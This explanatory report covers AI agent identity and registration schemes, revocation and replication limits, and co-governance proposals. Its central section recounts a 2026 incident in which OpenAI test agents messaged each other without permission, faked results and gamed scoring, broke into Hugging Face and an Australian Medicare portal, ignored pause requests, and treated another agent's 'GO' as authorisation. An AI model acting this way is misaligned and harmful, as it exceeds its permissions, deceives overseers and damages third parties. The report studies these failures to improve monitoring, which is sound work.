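An agent ID is a verifiable identifier that links an AI agent to its properties, its permissions and a responsible person or firm. Ball's plan for coexistence depends on agent IDs. No general system of them existed by December 2026, though researchers had designed parts of one and standards bodies had started work.

### Which agent, for whom and with what permission

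Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells an example from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. A personal assistant called Ezra runs errands for four clients. If one of them disputes a purchase, the store cannot prove who ordered it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices one client guessing passwords, it can ban only Ezra, which locks out the other three. Websites have the same problem when many people use the same AI agent.

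An overseer needs to know which agent acted, for whom, and with what permission. Otherwise it may stop the wrong agent or bill the wrong person. Knowing what the agent was permitted to do also helps explain what went wrong. If an agent with a $500 limit spends $5,000, some control has failed, but if its owner had approved $5,000, the mistake may be the owner's.

Many people lose this information by sharing their own passwords with agents. The practice has quickly become common, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If Alice shares her bank password, the bank's log shows that she moved money even when her agent did it.

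### Why copying breaks ordinary identity

Passports rely on each holder having one body for life. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out in the online magazine AI Frontiers that an AI agent, by contrast, can be cloned into identical copies, forked into different versions, or merged with another agent. They want an ID system that works for agents whether they exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

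A cloned agent may inherit its parent's authority. Many online services accept a secret string of characters, such as an API key, from anyone who presents it. If an agent keeps that string in its files, anyone who copies the files also gets the access. Keeping the secret in a chip or in the cloud provider's own systems would prevent this, because each clone would have to request a new one.

The ID must also identify the running copy of the software. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this copy an agent instance, meaning one model running for a particular user, with its own history and tools. Two instances of the same software can serve different people and behave differently, and an ID for the software alone would not distinguish them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that internet engineers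 have often blurred this distinction in their standards.

An accurate ID can also go out of date. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body, warns of "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its permissions stay the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Kantara also warns of IDs that stay valid after their agents are retired, which a thief could use.

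### An ID that hides the owner's name

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and standards and regulatory bodies, held in August 2026. It uses pairwise pseudonymous identifiers (PPIDs), which link an agent to a responsible person or firm without revealing who that is. The system works in four steps:

1. **Registration.** The agent registers with an independent registry and names its principal, the person or firm legally responsible for it. The registry can also hold a profile listing the underlying model, its safety evaluations, the company that provides the agent, what the agent may do and who approved that.
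2. **Issue.** The registry gives the agent a PPID.
3. **Checking.** A shop or bank dealing with the agent decides how much it needs to know. It can ignore the ID, confirm that one exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A shop selling a book might not check at all, while a bank might ask for proof that the agent may transfer $50,000.
4. **Tracing.** If the agent causes harm, the victim asks the registry who is responsible. A neutral third party can hold the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process.

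Hadfield and colleagues compare the PPID to a number plate, which means little to a passer-by but lets the authorities find the owner. The comparison is loose because everyone sees the same plate, whereas "pairwise" in digital identity normally means that each service sees a different identifier for the same holder, so a pharmacy and an airline cannot match their records.

Tracing an agent to its owner is only as reliable as the identity check at registration. If a fraudster registers an agent through a shell company, a victim who traces the agent will find only that company. An agent with no owner could register only if a person accepted responsibility for it or the law allowed the agent to be responsible for itself.

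The design is less complete on withdrawing permission. Hadfield and colleagues note that existing and proposed standards support revocable authority, but do not set out a procedure for revoking it. There are two obvious ways to do it. The registry could mark the permission as withdrawn, and services could check the registry before each transaction. Or the registry could issue digitally signed credentials that expire after, for example, an hour, and refuse to renew them once permission is withdrawn. Checking before each transaction stops the agent sooner. Expiry works even with services that never contact the registry, but they may keep accepting the agent until its credential expires.

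### One agent and three copies

Suppose a bakery has an agent, A, that may spend $1,000 a day on ingredients. On Monday morning, A makes three copies to bargain with three suppliers. The register might then look like this:

| Agent | Copied from | Responsible firm | Daily limit | May copy itself | Credential expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | Bakery | $400 | Yes, up to 3 copies | 12:00 |
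| A1 | A | Bakery | $200 | No | 12:00 |
| A2 | A | Bakery | $200 | No | 12:00 |
| A3 | A | Bakery | $200 | No | 12:00 |

At 11:20 the bakery discovers that A has been ordering from a fake supplier and withdraws its permission. The register cancels A, then finds and cancels every agent copied from A. If any of those had made copies, it would repeat the search until it found no more. A supplier that checks the register learns of the cancellations immediately, but one that relies on signed credentials could accept orders from the copies for another 40 minutes.

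The "copied from" column makes this possible. Without it, the bakery could search for the copies by hand or cancel all its agents, including one that runs the payroll. Cancelling every agent that uses the same software would also affect other companies.

Most of the other entries match a list by Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports that she wants each grant of authority to record who gave it, who acts and for whom, what they may do, whether the grant is still valid and whether they may pass it on. Copies also need a rule that they share a limit instead of each inheriting it in full. If each copy had received A's original limit, the four agents together could have spent $4,000 a day.

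Forks and merges make the register more complicated. If the bakery moves A2 to a different AI model, A2's old safety evaluations may no longer apply, so the register needs a new profile for A2 as well as its link to A. If A3 merges with a delivery company's agent, the register must list both parents. If the bakery later withdraws A, the merged agent should lose the permissions the bakery gave it but keep those from the delivery company.

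A register could also enforce a replication cap, because every copy needs its own credential. If the cap were three copies, the register would not issue a credential for a fourth. The count is kept outside the agents, so it avoids the copying errors that can occur when Ellery's lunar machines pass their counter from parent to offspring. Agent A could still secretly make a fourth copy, but that copy would have no credential of its own. If it used A's, it would lose access when A did.

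Keeping such a register would take a lot of computing. A million agents with hourly credentials would need 24 million renewals a day, and five-minute credentials would need 288 million. Very brief agents would add to the load, since a computer that ran one 20-millisecond agent after another would create 4.3 million of them a day. To reduce this load, parent agents could sign credentials for their own copies, and services could trace the signatures back to a registered ancestor. Cancelling the ancestor's credential would still cancel those of its descendants, but the register would no longer show how many descendants there were, so it could not be used to enforce the cap.

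### Stopping the copies themselves

Withdrawing an agent's permission makes services refuse it but does not switch it off. The bakery's copies would keep running and could still send emails or use any service that did not check permissions.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for Australia's industry department. The report does not commit the government to any policy. In one failure they describe, someone shuts down a supervising agent, but the agents it created keep running unnoticed. They suggest passing every shutdown order down to the supervisor's sub-agents, giving each agent a time limit in case the order does not arrive, and capping how many agents can run at once.

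Reid and colleagues also recommend an ID for each running agent, linked to a named person who oversees it. But even a perfect log of IDs can be misleading, because an agent without permission to make payments might ask an authorised agent to make one, and the log would show only an authorised payment. The researchers therefore propose checking permission again at every sensitive step and giving each sub-agent less authority than its parent. Sometimes no single agent is at fault, because the harm comes from many agents each doing something reasonable.

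Who can apply these controls depends on where the agents work, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A single organisation can shut down all its own agents, and they say mature standards already let it trace an agent to its owner. Companies that share a platform can agree on common rules, but each governs only its own agents. On the open internet nobody is in charge, and a company can only verify or refuse the agents it meets. A shared register would be most useful on the open internet, but it would also be hardest to set up there.

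### Managing contact and undoing harm

Chan, Wei and colleagues treat IDs as one part of a larger system, which they compare to the traffic lights and emergency lanes that make roads safer however well people drive. Attribution, which establishes who did what, includes IDs, links between an agent and a responsible person, and certificates that state, for example, which tools the agent can use.

The system would also manage agents' interactions with others. A website could give agents a separate entrance and close it if malicious software spread from agent to agent, while people continued to use the normal one. The separate entrance works only if agents use it, so Chan and colleagues suggest making it faster than the human one. They think introducing it is urgent, because agents will have less reason to use it once they can easily use ordinary websites.

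The remaining task is to detect and remedy harm, using incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. A company could use a rollback to reverse an agent's changes to its pay records. Rollbacks cannot make a leaked secret private again, and cryptocurrency payments generally cannot be reversed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes detecting and remedying harm as a less mature part of the infrastructure.

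Rollbacks have one advantage over IDs. A company can use rollbacks to fix its own agents' mistakes even if nobody else uses them, whereas an ID is useless until others recognise it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems work together, also puts identification first. Its September 2026 memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, grew out of a workshop held with the Brookings Institution in Paris. The foundation's announcement, *New Memo*, lists five areas for action. The first is developing standard agent IDs and registers of AI models. The others are testing agents together, monitoring them continuously with automatic containment, reporting incidents early, and using liability, insurance and government purchasing to reward good behaviour.

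The announcement gives no figures for the thresholds in the memo's title. A registration threshold based on the number of agents an owner runs would be easy to evade. If owners had to register only when they ran more than 100 agents, someone with 4,000 could divide them among 40 companies. A threshold based on what an agent does would be harder to avoid, because dividing up the agents would not change their actions. Hadfield and colleagues take this approach and suggest stricter checks for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

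### What standards bodies have adopted

By early December 2026, no official body had adopted a complete standard for agent identity. NIST had gone furthest in describing what such a standard should do. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to issue and revoke agents' keys and how to link agents to people. It received more than 600 responses.

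In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles based partly on those responses. Under these principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST admits current standards and technology do not fully meet the principles. It plans to test commercial products and publish a practical guide.

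In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on one related problem, protecting the access tokens that let software into an account. The guidelines help prevent token theft, but they do not create an ID or a register for AI agents.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, is working on how agents prove their identity and receive authority. Much of this work extends OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's calendar without learning their password. In October 2026, Flanagan cautioned in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the proposals under discussion had not been accepted as standards. OAuth currently also has a gap that matters when agents copy themselves. Chan and colleagues explain that its tokens belong to a single service, so they cannot link an agent's activity across services or connect a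 sub-agent to its creator.

Web Bot Auth, a narrower method, lets an automated program sign each request it sends to a website. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the program's operator publishes a matching key that the website uses to check the signature. The signature identifies the service that sent the request, but not, by itself, which copy of an agent made it or for whom.

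The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, launched a group on agent identity in July with the backing of 54 governments. The group cannot issue binding standards, but it sends its reports to bodies that can. It plans further meetings in Geneva in January 2027 and Dubai in May.

### Agents that never register

The most obvious objection to registration is that the agents an overseer most wants to find have the least reason to register. Criminals will not identify themselves as the owners of their agents, and an agent that has escaped its owner has no responsible person to list. A register might therefore contain mostly harmless agents, such as shopping assistants.

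Some unregistered agents could still be traced. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes placing a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that supplies the agent then searches its records for the text to identify the agent's owner. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to remove them. Other canaries carry the signal in their meaning, so they survive rewording, and an owner who filters them out also makes the agent worse at its job. The method can't trace an agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer, because no supplier has records of what it read.

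Registration does not make an agent safe either. William Zhang of the World Bank compares it to checking teenagers' names at the door of a party, which does not prevent trouble inside. Thieves can also steal a good agent's ID and use it to cause harm. The victim could then trace the ID to its rightful owner but not to the culprit.

### Privacy and the power of issuers

An agent can reveal more about its user than a web browser does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of this information, but a shared identifier could let several companies combine what each one learns. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked records could show attackers which agents are worth targeting.

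Giving each service a different PPID reduces this danger but may not remove it, because an unusual profile can identify an agent even when its number changes. If only one agent in the country uses a certain model and is allowed to spend exactly $7,350 a month on horse feed, two suppliers could easily recognise it as the same agent. Services should therefore see as little of the profile as possible.

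It is harder to prevent tracking by the registry itself. If every service checks with the registry before every transaction, its operator can see every service the agent uses. Signed credentials avoid this but take longer to cancel. As a compromise, services could download a list of cancelled credentials every few minutes, as web browsers can do for websites' security certificates. The operator would then not see which agent a service was checking.

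Whoever issues the IDs also gains power over who can use the web. Cloudflare keeps a directory of more than 800 known bots and agents. In November, Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, which sells technology for proving that a user is human, proposed graduated identity checks. A small developer might depend on such companies for access to much of the internet. Writing for EFF, Noble (2026) defends automated access in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* because it helps people find, preserve and analyse public information. An ID requirement for reading public pages could shut out archivists and researchers while doing little to stop fraud.

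Competition among ID issuers would limit each one's power, but bad agents could choose a careless issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, apparently because dubious sites had more to gain from the badge. Services would have to reject IDs from careless issuers, and someone would have to audit the issuers.

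### How many services would have to refuse

The main reply to the objection about unregistered agents is that services can refuse them. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a short piece of text in each request, and Muse did not. A large shop can impose such a rule without waiting for a standard. But any program can send or omit the text, so the magazine compares the rule to asking visitors to state their names at an unguarded door.

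To refuse agents, a service must also recognise those that pose as people. Chan and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs unreliable for this. Requiring every customer to prove they are human would burden everyone to catch a few agents. It is more reasonable to require ID for particular actions, whether a person or an agent takes them, as banks already do when someone opens an account.

The number of services that must refuse unidentified agents depends on the goal. A bank that refuses them protects its own customers even if every other bank accepts them.

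Cutting off an agent's income takes wider adoption, though perhaps less than expected. The agent in the earlier budget example earned $60 a day and paid $48 for its server. If customers providing a fifth of its income refused to deal with it, it would earn only enough to pay for that server and could not afford copies. If customers recognised the agent only half the time, those providing two-fifths of its income would have to refuse it whenever they recognised it. Both fractions assume that the agent cannot replace lost customers, so the real ones would probably be higher.

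Nearly every cloud provider would have to ask customers for ID to keep a self-replicating agent from renting a server, because the agent needs only one affordable provider that doesn't ask.

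## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test of monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI missed what its own agents were doing during internal tests of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A company should find it easier to monitor agents on its own computers than strangers' agents on the open internet.

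The agents did not copy their weights in any published account, and they still ran on OpenAI's computers. They were therefore far from self-sovereign agents, which would copy themselves and pay for their own computing. The incident tested whether a company could oversee a large population of agents, not whether anyone could stop agents from replicating.

### The attack

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off safeguards that limit customers' use of its models for hacking. About 95 per cent of the agents involved used an internal research model trained to be persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public.

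Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents working in parallel and started leaving them notes.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these exchanges during six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, on the evening of 8 July, 53 agents had posted there. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

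The group grew from one agent to 53 in three hours by recruiting agents, doubling on average about every half hour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and any that found the board could join. Someone who only counted running agents would have noticed nothing unusual, because OpenAI had started them all.

The agents got onto the internet and used login details they found there to enter Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, without breaching Modal itself. In late July, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts that agents had used on four other services during the incident. They used two of the accounts only to read data.

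The agents had worked out the expected answers to their tasks within hours, but they thought the scoring software would also check how they had found those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted security software flagged the intrusion, and the company cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

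Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose model had attacked it. Commercial AI models had refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used a downloadable model instead, which supports Dean Ball's argument that people need such models to defend themselves.

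OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, almost eight days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, and concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day, OpenAI staff found login details that Hugging Face had replaced after the attack, and realised that the two companies might be investigating the same agents.

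### Watching the group as well as each agent

The records of individual agents contained plenty of evidence, including statements by some agents that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI had software that looks for misconduct in a model's written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may overstate how well the software would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

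Even good monitoring of individual agents can miss how their actions fit together. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as permission. An overseer who read only the first agent's record might see an agent following an instruction, and would have to trace the message to learn that no person had sent it.

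Other agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of completing a task but might help the rest cheat. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed on parts of them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

An overseer could have used simple checks to spot the group. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so any message between them should have raised an alarm. The storage area they used as their main message board held about 20 million entries, including about 1.2 million messages or pieces of files. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of the rest also came from attempts to cheat. Anyone who checked ten entries at random would almost certainly have found something wrong.

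Agents' records can also be unreliable. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked results, though the investigators found only small tests meant to fool the scoring software rather than people. An overseer therefore needs a second record that the agents cannot alter. The agents also had trouble trusting each other. After one accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 published keys for signing their messages, a homemade form of agent ID.

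The investigators needed AI to read this much material. They used about $400,000 in computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, reviewing 20,000 agents would cost $6 million, though routine monitoring could be much less thorough. The AI analysts made mistakes that people took some time to catch. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. Using a model from another company would reduce this risk.

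### Whether the agents formed a society

The agents set up mailboxes, divided work and let others veto risky steps, which helps explain the talk of agent "civilisations". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

Sceptics think such accounts read too much into the record. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, part of a series on AI hype by the security company Recorded Future, agrees that the incident should worry security managers, but not for the reasons OpenAI gives. It blames the way people managed the system.

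The investigators' own report contains good evidence for caution. They warn that their AI analysts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. According to OpenAI, some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. During the period studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scoring software. Much of its activity ended early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once for reasons the investigators could not establish.

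"Civilisation" therefore overstates what was a few days of improvised cooperation. But the group broke into Hugging Face despite poor coordination, and it did things that the investigators doubt a single agent could have done. An overseer has to watch for such groups whether or not they resemble a society.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, but some refused and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Companies could use such objections by giving agents a way to report other agents to a person.

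### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times before the attack, and again on 19 July, after it had ended:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
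| 5 July | An outage, and signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Rebuilding the service erased the first message board, but agents had started another by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. More sensors might have helped, but the company also needed a rule for when an alert must stop a test, and someone with the authority to stop it.

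OpenAI has since introduced such a rule. The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff could let the test run because they saw no need to stop it, whereas now they would need evidence that it was safe to continue. False alarms will interrupt useful research, so managers will have to resist pressure to reclassify serious alerts as minor ones.

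### The Medicare breach and the duty to tell others

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role the day it discovered it, but took much longer to warn Australia about a smaller breach. On 18 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read public and non-public files, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

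| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim detects it | By 13 July | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identifies its role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened. The company took up to 55 days to identify the breach, which it found in a review covering billions of agent runs, and then at least 29 days to send a warning. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

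OpenAI sent the warning to a public inbox for security tips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, officials checked the inbox only once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, based on documents released by the government, that staff saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and that the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. A government that wants quick warnings must therefore provide an inbox that staff monitor around the clock.

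Regulators could give companies five days to warn anyone their agents had broken into, as long as the EU's code of practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days had started on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 17 August. This deadline would not shorten the time before a company discovers a break-in, and it could encourage a company to look less carefully. Regulators would therefore need to require monitoring as well as prompt warnings.

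Monitoring for groups of agents would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the reports describe a single agent. That case needed a check on the agent's actions or better detection by the portal itself.

Platformer notes that OpenAI had no obligation to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. The disclosure let outsiders learn from the incident, but another company could have revealed much less.

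### What changed afterwards

By 23 July, OpenAI had locked away the main research model's weights, and two days later it stopped all use of the model. It also paused some training in August to strengthen its security.

A longer list of changes followed a separate event. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. This happened less than a month after OpenAI published its August plan for stronger isolation, so either the new barriers were inadequate or the company had not finished installing them.

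OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. In August it still planned to allow live page access for some research, case by case. A complete ban is easier to monitor because staff can treat any live connection as a violation without judging its purpose.

A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In July, the agents averaged about 580 messages and files an hour, so they would have sent about six in that time. They could have sent another 580 before the order, during the two half-hour periods allowed for raising and checking an alert. Faster shutdown would have made little difference in July, because almost eight days passed before the alert.

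OpenAI alone decides when to use the pause, the internet ban and the halt system, and it could weaken them if they slowed its research too much.

The White House has secured broader commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement an accord that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

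Outside auditors could check whether a company's monitors cover all its agents and whether staff act on warnings. But the accord is voluntary, and the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have no common rules to check against. Neither deadline would by itself require a company to tell an organisation that the company's agents had broken into its systems.

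## Dividing authority between people, operators and machines

Co-governance divides authority over a system among several parties, such as public bodies, operators, affected people and the system's own decision rules. By contrast, OpenAI alone decides when to halt its agents. Under co-governance of a robot factory, a company might run the machines, residents might vote on a maximum size, and software might block any order that would exceed it. Researchers in Switzerland have tried part of this idea on a small cabin, and a 2026 proposal would apply it to a whole economy of AI agents.

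### A cabin that holds its own money

In 2018 the Swiss think tank Dezentrum proposed no1s1, short for "no one's one", a house that would own and manage itself. Researchers at ETH Zurich then built a prototype, a wooden meditation cabin with a solar panel, a small computer and an electronic lock. *Decentralised Governance for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nabben, Wang and Zargham, 2024) describes how it works.

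The cabin keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy so that nobody can quietly alter it. Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, handle payments and access. A visit has five steps:

1. The battery level determines how long a visitor may stay. At 80 per cent charge, visitors can choose more than two hours.
2. The visitor picks a time and pays a deposit into the cabin's own digital wallet.
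3. The visitor receives a QR code and shows it to a camera at the door.
4. The software checks the payment on the blockchain and, if the cabin is empty, unlocks the door.
5. A sensor detects the visitor inside, and the software turns others away.

Visits happen without a person's approval, and no landlord collects the money. However, the deposit was usually one unit of a test currency with no real value, so the trial showed that the payment system worked, but not that a building could pay for its own repairs. *Autonomous Building Cyber-Physical Systems Using Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2024) adds that the prototype contained no AI, so the software could follow its rules but not judge cases they did not cover.

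The team did not settle who may change those rules, which matters because the cabin could outlast everyone who first agreed on them. Nabben and colleagues suggest giving a say to the people who paid for the cabin, use it or maintain it, or to some mixture of the three. Some might have a vote and others only a right to propose changes or veto them. The choice matters because investors might want higher prices than visitors do. Nabben and colleagues warn that software told only to maximise revenue would fill the cabin as often as possible and spend as little as it could on cleaning. They want people to set broader aims, such as keeping the cabin affordable.

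Until someone settles the question, the real power probably lies with whoever can reprogram the small computer, because it controls the wallet.

A research project on the no1s1 cabin at ZHAW, a university in Zurich, ended in May 2024, according to the university's *no1s1* page. Similar ventures have had trouble governing themselves. Most are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that manage shared property through smart contracts, usually by voting. *DAO as digital governance tool for collaborative housing* (2025) reports that CityDAO, whose members own land together in the United States, has struggled to find a lasting way to govern itself, and that the housing platform DOMA is inactive. In many DAOs, a few people hold most of the control, voting power depends on wealth, and hardly anyone takes part.

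The cabin cannot copy itself, but Plantoid, a related artwork, comes closer. It is a metal flower that collects money through smart contracts and produces more flowers with human help. If each new flower or cabin also received a vote, the unanswered question of who changes the rules would become urgent.

### Three branches for an economy of agents

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, gives a much fuller answer to that question, though for AI agents instead of buildings. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose blockchain the plan would use. The proposal objects to systems in which one agent plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. It would separate these jobs, as constitutions separate the powers of government:

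| Branch | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | AI agents | Divide a job into tasks and write a smart contract with limits and penalties |
| Execution | Software and worker agents | Carry out the tasks, using only the tools and data the contract allows |
| Adjudication | People, helped by monitoring software | Stop dangerous work, settle disputes and punish breaches |

In Ruan's proposal, agents that write the rules cannot carry them out, and a committee of people writes a charter that overrides anything the agents agree on. Every agent must also have a human owner, who can lose a deposit or the right to run agents if the agent breaks the rules. Ruan concedes that a single company could do all this with an ordinary database, and thinks a blockchain is necessary only when strangers' agents deal with each other across the internet.

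### One disputed payment

Ruan illustrates the plan with an invented case. A bank has 847 cross-border payments to settle, worth €47.3 million in total. The legislative agents write a contract that holds back any payment whose recipient has had bad press in the previous 36 months. During execution, a compliance agent finds an article from March 2023 about a Brazilian commodity trader and holds back €340,000. The software holds back six payments in all and sends the other 841. The job takes 71 minutes.

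Three days later, the trader's lawyers complain that the record is out of date because the company has since fixed the problem. The case goes to a panel of three: a compliance officer from the bank, an examiner appointed by NetX's governing organisation, and a specialist authorised by Singapore's financial regulator. They read the log and find that the agent followed the contract. The fault was in the rule, which made no exception for problems already fixed. On the third day, the panel votes 3–0 to approve the payment and recommends adding an exception.

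The panel can only recommend the exception. Its recommendation goes back to the legislative side, where automated bodies check it against the charter and a human board approves it. The new rule then applies to later payments. Correcting the rule is the main strength of the design, since punishing the agent would have left the bad rule in place.

The panel is less balanced than it looks because the bank whose rule caused the dispute has a seat and the trader does not. Nobody has tried the system on a real dispute. The example also contains mistakes. The bank sets aside only €195,720 for all six held payments, which is less than the disputed payment alone. The job runs on 11 March 2026, so an article from the first ten days of March 2023 would have been too old to count, but the panel never asks for the article's exact date.

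### Captured overseers and the first institution

Ruan would add more than 60 automated institutions to run the economy, including compliance monitors and auditors of rating agencies. Such an overseer might come to serve the agents it oversees, a problem known as capture. Ruan writes that this could happen through persistent lobbying, reliance on information from the overseen agents, or collusion among them. One suggested remedy is to compare each overseer's decisions with its written duties and investigate large differences.

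Somebody would have to make that comparison, and the auditors could be captured too. Ruan wants the chain of auditors to end with a human board, but has not settled who would hold the board to account. In the payment example, the body that settles disputes receives 3.5 per cent of the reward for the job, so its income would grow with the number of jobs, which might make it reluctant to stop them.

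Another unsolved problem is the order in which to create the institutions. Ruan thinks the court must exist before any institution that can impose penalties, and a register of citizens before any vote. The proposal lists eight institutions that a single company would need at the start and twelve more for a group of companies, but it does not prove that any particular order is safe.

The ordinary procedure cannot create the first institutions. A new institution needs the court's approval and then a vote, and both require the register, because the court draws its jurors from it. But the register is itself an institution that needs approval. Someone would have to appoint the first jurors or compile the first register outside the ordinary procedure. Those founders could admit their allies, who would then approve everything that followed. One safeguard would be to make the founding appointments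 temporary and to vote again on the founders' decisions once the ordinary procedure works.

### Ostrom's conditions

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources, such as fishing grounds and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles behind arrangements that lasted. Under the principles relevant here, a defined group controls the resource, and the people who live under the rules help to make them. Members' behaviour is open to monitoring, and penalties start small and rise with repeated offences. Ostrom later stressed the value of many independent decision-making centres, the opposite of the single world administrator proposed for molecular factories.

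Ruan argues that a blockchain suits these principles because monitoring and rising penalties both need a shared record of how members behaved. That is plausible while the members stay the same. But membership could change faster among AI agents than in a fishing village, because an agent's owner may be able to double its copies in less than a month.

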